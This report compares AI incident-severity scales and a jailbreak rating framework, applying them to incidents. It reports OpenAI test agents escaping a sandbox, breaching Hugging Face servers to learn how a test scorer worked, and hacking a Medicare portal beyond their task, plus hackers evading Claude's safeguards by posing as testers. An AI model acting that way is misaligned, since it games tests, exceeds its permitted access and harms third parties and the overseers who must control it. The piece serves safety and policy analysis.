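The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". An incident escalates if it meets criterion 3, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. An alert means sharing information or offering help, and it applies to revealing near misses and to incidents that matter across borders but aren't severe enough to escalate.

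Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from 27 candidates. They left out intent because investigators rarely know it early, and because the World Health Organization's outbreak rules apply whether a disease spread naturally or somebody released it. They treated the number of people affected as part of severity.

The level 4 threshold for deaths is higher than California's. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths under the anchors that the Delphi study used, so an accident that killed 60 people could meet California's definition of a catastrophe without reaching level 4.

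### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether the procedure would have triggered a response to each of ten documented incidents, which criterion would have been met, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries involved or the data available from the developer, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
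|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
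| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
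| A linked network of websites seeded chatbots' training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on separate, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as the espionage case. It also gave a sensible result for Moltbook, where researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, but the incident met the near-miss criterion because an attacker with the same access could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

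The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. Investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed criterion 1, causation. Criterion 3 is meant to cover AI help with such weapons, but an assessor who discards a case at criterion 1 never reaches it. Letting suspected weapons cases past criterion 1 on weak evidence would fix this but cause more false alarms.

The procedure discarded the other two cases because of how it defines its subject. The military case was outside its scope, regardless of the harm. In the shooting case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so AI was a possible means of preventing the attack rather than a cause. Someone could still record that case on the OECD's form, which lists "failure to act" and "human error" as possible links between AI and an incident.

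The coding agent incident looks like a loss of control, which would require immediate escalation under criterion 3. It led only to an alert, probably because nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

Two of the escalations are less certain than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the chatbot users' distress reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining categories. The cases escalated only because the assessors treated many small harms as one and judged the total to be severe. That may be the right result, but another team could have applied the same descriptions and stopped at level 3.

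The same people designed the procedure and tested it, so they had no independent list of incidents that ought to escalate. The test can show where the rules are hard to apply, but it can't measure how often they miss an incident that should escalate. The last two incidents in the table share an entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes the sample slightly smaller than ten.

### Why rules miss incidents

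Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four patterns in how people write the rules, and find examples in the EU AI Act and SB 53.

#### Waiting for confirmed harm

Most of the legal triggers apply only after harm has happened. A developer might see its model help someone plan a biological weapon, but not what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Outbreak rules already work this way, requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

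They count only one exception in current law, SB 53's trigger for a model that deceives its developer. The EU code's five-day rule for stolen weights appears to be another, although the code is voluntary.

#### Rating each incident alone

At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate level 2 or 3, and an assessor who rated them one at a time would never escalate any of them. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply to "a single incident", with no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules, however, require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause.

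The size of a combined incident depends on how broadly an assessor defines its root cause. The Grok images are one incident if the cause is one company's image generator, but they are part of a much larger incident, which includes other companies' products, if the cause is the general ability of image generators to undress people. Criterion 4 allows technical, capability and contextual causes, so an assessor can choose either.

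#### Thresholds that nobody can apply, or that are too high

To report a breach of fundamental-rights law under the EU AI Act, a developer must first work out which obligations are relevant, what would breach each one, and how a breach would appear in its own data. California's two numerical thresholds are easy to apply but leave a large gap. For example, a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

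The financial rules use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. These are a good model where the company can measure an incident's effects. A bank knows how many of its customers can't log in, but an AI developer often doesn't know what happened to a user after a conversation ended.

#### Treating a continuing harm as an event

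Some harms are continuous, with no beginning or end to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An escalation rule triggered by the existence of such cases would always be in effect, while a rule that required each case to qualify on its own would never take effect.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. Suppose the baseline is 0.07% of 700 million users affected, or 490,000 people, and the tolerance is 0.09%. A rise to 0.10% would trigger a report. But if the number of users doubled while the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 490,000 people would be affected without triggering one. A regulator would need to limit the total number of people affected as well as the rate. Under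 this method, any harm already in the baseline is also treated as acceptable.

A legal threshold for harm to chatbot users' mental health or judgement would need data that nobody yet collects in a common form. OpenAI counts signs of mental-health emergencies, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations could seriously undermine a user's own judgement or control. Anthropic found this potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations it studied, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap but can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues therefore want agreed definitions first, then continuous monitoring, and only then thresholds. They also argue for mandatory reporting, because developers can see most early warnings but have the least incentive to disclose them.

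Some incidents would go undetected even if every developer shared its data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and the AI systems' records would not have revealed the pattern.

### Control incidents and near misses in US guidance

ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA therefore defines an "SI control incident" and an "SI control near-miss".

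As the National Law Review explains, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. It could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for instance by making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders or moving a machine without permission. The limits it breaks may be implicit, so an action can count as a control incident even if the operator never specifically banned it.

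The near-miss definition requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident. This is narrower than the OECD's "plausibly", but neither standard specifies a probability. Neither US definition requires harm, so both avoid the first of the four patterns.

The TechRadar contributor objects that the definition excludes agents following an attacker's hidden instructions and models that someone has deliberately sabotaged. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital suffers the same loss whether or not an attacker or saboteur was behind it. The exclusion makes sense for studying how agents behave when nobody tells them to misbehave, but it would be a mistake in a scale that rates harm.

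The agencies recommend severity scoring as part of preparing for incidents, but they provide no levels, anchors or worked examples. "Significant" is the only word in their definition that sets a minimum, and each company will have to decide what it means, so two companies could follow the guidance and still give the same event different scores.

Companies don't have to share those scores with anyone. Under the guidance, they should first meet their existing legal duties and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports on a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Depending on how Congress defines "security incident," the bill might not cover an agent that broke its operator's limits without compromising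 any computer system.

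## The Frontier Model Forum's rating of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model past its safeguards. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates jailbreaks from low to critical. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates the flaw itself, so a jailbreak can get a high rating before anyone has used it to do harm. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework a rough analogue of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software.

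### How CVSS scores a software flaw

CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system, but the scores usually come from the company that makes the software or from analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the rater answers eight questions. Four are about how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, and whether the attack needs special conditions, an account or some action by a user. Three are about how much data an attacker could read or change, and how badly they could disrupt access to the system. The last is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

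If the damage can't spread, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. V, X, P and U are weights for the four answers about how easy the flaw is to exploit. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without an account or help from a user, has an exploitability of 3.89. If the attacker can read all the data but do nothing else, the impact is 3.60 and the score is 7.5, or High. If the attacker can also change the data and shut the system down, the impact is 5.87 and the score is 9.8, or Critical. A flaw with no impact scores 0, no matter how easy it is to exploit.

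CVSS measures severity, but many organisations use it as a measure of risk. Under the payment card industry's rules, for example, a shop generally fails its external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more. The score doesn't measure whether anyone is attacking that flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected to this use of CVSS in 2018. They also argued that nobody had justified the formula, which turns ranked answers such as "low" and "high" into numbers and then multiplies them. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with groups of similar flaws that experts had ranked against one another. The experts still relied on judgement, but they judged whole flaws instead of separate weights.

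Raters may also disagree with their own earlier scores. Julia Wunder and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg asked 59 CVSS users to rescore flaws they had scored in an earlier survey, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time.

FIRST also publishes a forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which addresses the first objection. Every day, a statistical model estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each publicly catalogued flaw at least once in the next 30 days. A flaw's EPSS probability can jump when someone publishes working attack code, even though its CVSS score may stay the same for years. Researchers can check the forecasts by seeing whether attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability within those 30 days. EPSS doesn't measure consequences, so a security team needs the CVSS score too. It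 also can't cover flaws that only attackers know about.

### Four components

The Forum's framework has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe how serious a jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely it is to become a problem. This table gives the two ends of each component, as Tom's Hardware describes them:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
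|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
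| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Raters add the scores to reach the final rating, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on what the other three can do. Here are two imaginary jailbreaks:

| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
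| Jailbreak B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

B ranks below A, despite its higher total, because it has a gain of 0, meaning it gives an attacker nothing that other tools don't already provide. Its total is higher because it works for many tasks and any novice can find and use it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic, an attack that people can already buy on the black market. A jailbreak that only helped with such an attack would have no gain, but one that made the attack more powerful than anything on sale could score higher. The Forum says that a jailbreak with a gain of 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

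The limit keeps developers from spending time on jailbreaks that make little difference to attackers, but it also discards information. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar limit in software that tests computer systems for security flaws. Each CVSS score is capped according to what the software has demonstrated. If the software reached a flaw but took no data, the score can't exceed 6.9, the top of the Medium band. However, the software also records a second score for the worst that could have happened. Jailbreak B's total of 9 could likewise appear beside its final rating, as a sign of how widely people might use it.

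Adding the four scores has the same weakness as averaging the MIT tracker's levels, because one step in scope may matter much more or less than one step in ease of discovery. Addition could be defended if each step stood for the same factor, such as three times the danger. The scores would then work as logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so the total would represent severity multiplied by likelihood. But anchors such as "a novice can use it" don't specify any factor. The likelihood scores also aren't probabilities, so the framework has no equivalent of EPSS. Building one would require records of how often attackers use each jailbreak, and most of those records belong to the developers.

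### Two earlier schemes

The Forum's framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, when it re-released its Claude Fable 5 model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic was writing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners and had explicitly modelled it on CVSS. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

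The July draft has almost the same four components and adds up their scores to reach a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed one critical flaw in very widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

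Anthropic also explains that gain depends on expertise in hacking, while ease of use depends on expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert-level attacks and still be very hard for most hackers to operate. Anthropic adds that the gain is lower if only some of the model's answers work and an expert has to identify them.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a different approach. 0DIN is a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, and its score runs from 0 to 10:

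Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that works on every model could score close to 10 even if it provided no new capability. The Forum's rating includes capability gain, but none of its four components measures how many developers' models a jailbreak affects, so a flaw common to the whole industry could get the same rating as one in a single product.

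### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which changes as models improve. The same jailbreak on the same model may therefore get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026. If by 2028 several free tools could do everything Jailbreak A makes possible, and its method had become public, its gain would fall from 2 to 0 and its ease of discovery would rise from 1 to 3. The total would still be 6, but the zero for gain would put A at the bottom.

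Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that enabled a model to find it then would have been serious. A jailbreak that did so today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The flaw's own CVSS score has remained 10 since 2021.

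Some developers rate whole models in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its Critical rating for cyberattacks only to a model that contributes decisively to a severe attack on infrastructure or to a broad shift in favour of attackers. The rating also requires that neither an openly released model nor a leading model without robust safeguards could have made the same contribution.

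A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix this week. Blocking a jailbreak does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and stricter safeguards also hinder people who use the models to defend their systems. But a moving baseline is a serious defect for comparisons over time. If the average rating fell between 2026 and 2028, the cause could be better safeguards or better tools for attackers. If a company released a powerful hacking model that anyone could download and run without safeguards, the gain from every comparable jailbreak would drop to 0, and the ratings would improve even though the public was in more danger.

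The top score for capability gain also changes in meaning as models improve. A 3 means that a jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, so a 3 for a 2028 model could represent far more dangerous abilities than a 3 for a 2026 model. If a weak model can do no more than existing tools even without safeguards, a jailbreak that removes all its safeguards fits the descriptions of both 0 and 3. Raters would presumably choose 0, since the Forum wants to count only new capabilities.

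Palermo values for asteroids also depend on a baseline, but the background impact rate is part of the formula, so anyone can recalculate an old value with a new rate. A jailbreak rating could be nearly as easy to update if it came with a date and a list of the models and tools the rater used for comparison. The Forum could also keep a jailbreak's original rating beside its current one, just as economists publish prices both in the money of the day and adjusted for inflation.

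### Developers as authors and raters

The companies that wrote the framework also make many of the models whose jailbreaks it will rate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Software companies often score their own flaws under CVSS, but outside researchers can usually get a copy of the software and check the scores. For a jailbreak, a gain of 3 depends on how the model performs without safeguards, and developers rarely let outsiders run the model without them. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies that have run models this way.

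A developer may have strong reasons to prefer a low rating. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic published its draft when the model returned. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the draft was meant to help companies and governments discuss such risks. If officials start using the ratings to decide whether a model can stay on sale, a great deal of money could depend on a single point of capability gain. Disputes over that point would be hard to settle because the baseline moves, and a developer could argue that a rival's model already offered the same help.

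Outsiders have been readier to welcome a common scale than to trust developers to run one. Resilient Cyber considered the July draft significant because it showed that the leading AI companies had reached a conclusion that software security teams reached years ago. Outside researchers writing in AI Frontiers complain that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak report to the right team, so the researchers had to rely on personal contacts. Better scoring won't help with jailbreaks that go unreported. The researchers also think outside pressure, not greater risk, is why Anthropic has a more open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks than for those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

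Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft, a member of the Forum, holds that an incident's severity depends more on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, than on the jailbreak technique. This view is compatible with the Forum's framework if the framework is used only for flaws. None of the framework's four components covers what the model is connected to, although the same jailbreak could do little in a chatbot with no access to other systems and a great deal in an agent that can open a company's customer records.

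*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would move the task from developers to US government agencies and national laboratories. They would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would apply to whole models, so developers would still need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

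The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari says the Forum also plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks. The most useful test would have several raters, including some from outside the member companies, score the same jailbreaks separately. Capability gain deserves the closest attention, because it limits the whole rating and requires raters to know what the best available tools can do, including those on the black market.

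## Four AI incidents rated on the existing scales

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 get very different ratings depending on the scale or test. In two, OpenAI agents broke into outside computer systems without instructions to do so. In the third, hackers used Anthropic's model as a tool. The fourth is a teenager's death that his parents blame on a chatbot.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in the software that supplied their program packages and reached the internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes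 that handle its datasets), gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some identified the attack as outside their task and took part anyway.

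The known consequences were small. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content beyond five datasets, apparently all connected with hacking tests. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages.

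Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and that alarm was about separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators made the connection on 20 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

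### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and texts tabled in parliament.

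OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the system that handles patients' claims. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody contained this incident while it was happening. Australian systems did not detect it. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff did not see the email until the following afternoon.

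### The espionage campaign, September 2025

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few key steps.

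A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days, and notified the victims and the authorities. It did not name the victims or put a value on their losses.

### The death alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened.

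In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it. Both sides agree that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, so the rating depends on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

### The ratings

Only the last row of this table contains published results. The other rows apply published criteria unofficially, for this comparison, including some rules that were not in force when the incidents happened. The MIT tracker's own ratings may differ.

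| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Espionage | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker's anchors, direct harm | 2, Minor | 1, Negligible | 3, Substantial | 3, Substantial, if ChatGPT contributed |
| OECD terms | AI incident and serious AI hazard | AI hazard | Serious AI incident | Serious AI incident, if ChatGPT contributed |
| EU serious-incident test | Probably met, as a cybersecurity breach | Not met | Probably met, as a cybersecurity breach | Met once OpenAI suspects a link |
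| US control incident | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| INES: people and the environment | 0 | 0 | Excluded | 4, if ChatGPT caused the death |
| INES: barriers and controls | No usable anchor | 0 | Excluded | 0 |
| INES: defence in depth | 3 | 2 | Excluded | 2 or 3 |
| **INES: highest result** | **3** | **2** | **Excluded** | **4, or 2 or 3 without causation** |
| Published result: Gomez and colleagues' escalation procedure | Not tested | Not tested | Escalate | Not tested alone; cases of chatbot users in crisis escalated as a group |

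### Reasons for the harm ratings

Hugging Face lost control of private code, credentials and some data, but it replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. That fits "limited or reversible", the anchor for Minor intangible harm. Counting the cost of the response could raise the level to Substantial. METR alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which is within the Minor band, but two companies' repairs and lost research time could easily have taken the total past the $1 million threshold.

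The Medicare agent obtained aggregate statistics and the names and contents of some internal files. The direct harm is Negligible, although the government's investigation must have cost more than $10,000, the threshold for Minor.

The main harm from the espionage campaign is that a foreign government obtained information. The harm is lasting, so it rates at least Substantial. A rater could also call it irreversible, the anchor for Severe, because nobody can make a government forget what it has learned. Gomez and colleagues apparently took this view, since they escalated the case and none of their triggers for immediate escalation seems to apply, so it must have reached level 4. The table gives Substantial because the tracker's rule is to choose the lower level when in doubt.

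An incident with one death is rated Substantial. The tracker is based on reports, including reports of allegations, so the incident would presumably get that rating even without a court ruling.

The OECD's terms rank the incidents in a similar order but describe the Hugging Face case more fully. It is an AI incident because it damaged the company's property, and a serious AI hazard because of what the agents could have done with their access. On 13 July the agents changed a private Hugging Face source repository and triggered its automatic build process. The proposed change never reached the company's products, but if it had, the agents' code could have run on customers' computers.

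The Medicare case involved so little direct harm that "AI hazard" fits best. However, the OECD also counts indirect harm, so a rater who included the cost of the investigation would call the case an AI incident. The hazard category is very broad. *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also labels a government precaution an "AI hazard", though nothing had yet gone wrong when it was taken.

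The espionage and the death are both serious AI incidents, the first because it seriously harmed the organisations' property and rights, and the second because a person died. The OECD's wording covers harm to which AI contributed "directly or indirectly", so the Raines would not have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause.

### Reasons for the legal and control ratings

Neither hack by OpenAI's agents caused any of the harms listed in the EU AI Act on a scale that most people would call serious. The code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, and on a natural reading this includes cyberattacks carried out by a model. OpenAI would then have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within five days of 20 July. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype, and OpenAI might have argued that the Act largely exempts research on unreleased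 models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on the market.

The espionage meets the test for the same reason. The Medicare breach probably doesn't, since the agent ran a few commands on a standalone server and left. If the breach had qualified under the 15-day rule, counting from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent the email.

Under the AI Act, the duty to report begins when a provider suspects that its system caused a death, so a company in the *Raine* case would not have to accept blame before reporting. But a company that sincerely believed its chatbot was not responsible could still decide it had nothing to report.

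Both OpenAI hacks are control incidents under the US guidance. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and they defeated explicit limits on internet access. In the Medicare case the limit was partly implicit, because a request to research medical spending doesn't include permission to hack a government server. The Medicare case also seems "significant" enough, since the agent ran its own instructions on a government computer after the portal had refused it. OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the guidance doesn't define the word.

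The espionage case does not meet the US test because people instructed the model. They lied to it about their purpose, but it attacked the targets they chose. The *Raine* case does not meet the test because the alleged harm came from conversation, and ChatGPT was not acting as an agent that broke its operator's limits.

### Reasons for the nuclear ratings

Applying INES to AI incidents means reading "people and the environment" as harm outside the developer, "barriers and controls" as damage to the developer's own systems, and "defence in depth" as the failure of layers meant to contain the AI or protect its users. Most of the scale's anchors don't carry over, because computer systems have no equivalent of measures such as terabecquerels of iodine.

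The barrier criterion in INES is hard to apply to AI incidents. On 19 July, OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached stored passwords and keys. That is serious internal damage, but the INES level depends on the share of a reactor's fuel that has melted, and there is no agreed equivalent for a cluster.

Defence in depth is easier to apply. OpenAI had several layers of protection, and the agents got through them more than once:

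- In late May, agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed this and the message board, but the leaders who handled later alerts did not know how much they mattered.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package software. They took it offline and added restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July.
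- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this record as a failure to act on several warnings. If no adequate layer of defence remained, the intrusion would rate at least level 3 on INES. A rater might instead count Hugging Face's own detection as a working layer, which would put the rating at level 2 or 3, and the missed warnings could add one level. In either case, INES caps ratings based on defence in depth at level 3.

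The Medicare breach also got past every layer, including monitoring at both ends. It rates lower because INES lowers the maximum rating when even the worst outcome would be limited, and this portal held no patient records. This rating treats the portal as the installation. If the agent is the installation instead, the case for level 3 is about as strong as it is for the Hugging Face incident, because the agent might have tried the same thing on a more sensitive server.

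INES excludes deliberate attacks, so the espionage gets no rating. For the *Raine* case, a single death would mean level 4, but INES counts only deaths that radiation causes directly, and a strict rater would want similarly direct causation here. Without it, the rater could still apply the defence-in-depth criterion, which covers failures of safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A safeguard that weakens when a user in crisis relies on it would justify level 2 or 3, even if a court found that ChatGPT didn't cause this death.

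### Why the results disagree

The espionage and the death rank highest by realised harm, followed by the Hugging Face case and then the Medicare case. Only the two least harmful cases meet the US test.

The Hugging Face incident rates low on the harm scales partly because the agents were looking for information about a scoring program, and attacked the company as a possible source. The damage was small, but not because of any OpenAI safeguard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat. The best reason to take the level 3 rating seriously is that agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm.

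OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards for the test, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A high rating for lost safeguards therefore applies to OpenAI's research environment in July 2026, not to ChatGPT. But the problem was not confined to hacking exercises, because the Medicare agent, which also lacked the usual safeguards, was doing ordinary research.

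Each test sets a different standard of proof for Adam Raine's death. The tracker can rate an allegation, and a suspicion is enough under the EU rule, but the OECD requires at least an indirect contribution and INES requires a direct cause. Raters could agree on every fact about his conversations and still record his death as a serious AI incident on one scale and leave it off another.

The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack looked alike to their victims. In both, an AI system searched for weaknesses, collected credentials and copied private data faster than any human team could. They differed in who decided to attack, which affects only their ratings on the US test and INES.

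### From first disclosure to later findings

Several of these ratings would have changed as more became known:

| Date | What became known | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| 16 July 2026 | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken in; the company was still checking customer data | Harm provisionally Minor; control status unknown; INES would probably exclude it as an attack |
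| 21 July | OpenAI said its own models were responsible | Becomes a control incident; defence in depth 3 |
| Late July | Customer content accessed was limited to five datasets | Minor confirmed |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warnings since May | No change, because defence in depth stops at 3 |
| **Medicare portal** | | |
| 24 September 2026 | The government announced the breach | Negligible harm; control incident |
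| 23 November | Tabled documents gave a detailed timeline | No change in level, but stronger evidence for the control rating |
| **Espionage** | | |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic announced the campaign | Substantial; not a control incident |
| 2026 | Gomez and colleagues published their test | Escalate, which implies Severe |
| ***Raine*** | | |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents sued | From no AI incident to Substantial, provisionally |
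| November 2025 | OpenAI denied causation | Same level, with less confidence |

The largest change came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while being tested. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an openly released one without restrictions. Either would have suggested a person behind the attack, as in the espionage case. OpenAI's disclosure moved the event into a different category on two of the five tests, although no new harm had come to light.

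By contrast, the findings of 26 August made the failure look considerably worse, since staff had seen parts of it weeks before the attack. An INES-style rating could not rise to reflect this because it was already at its limit, so anyone following only the rating would have missed what OpenAI and METR reported.

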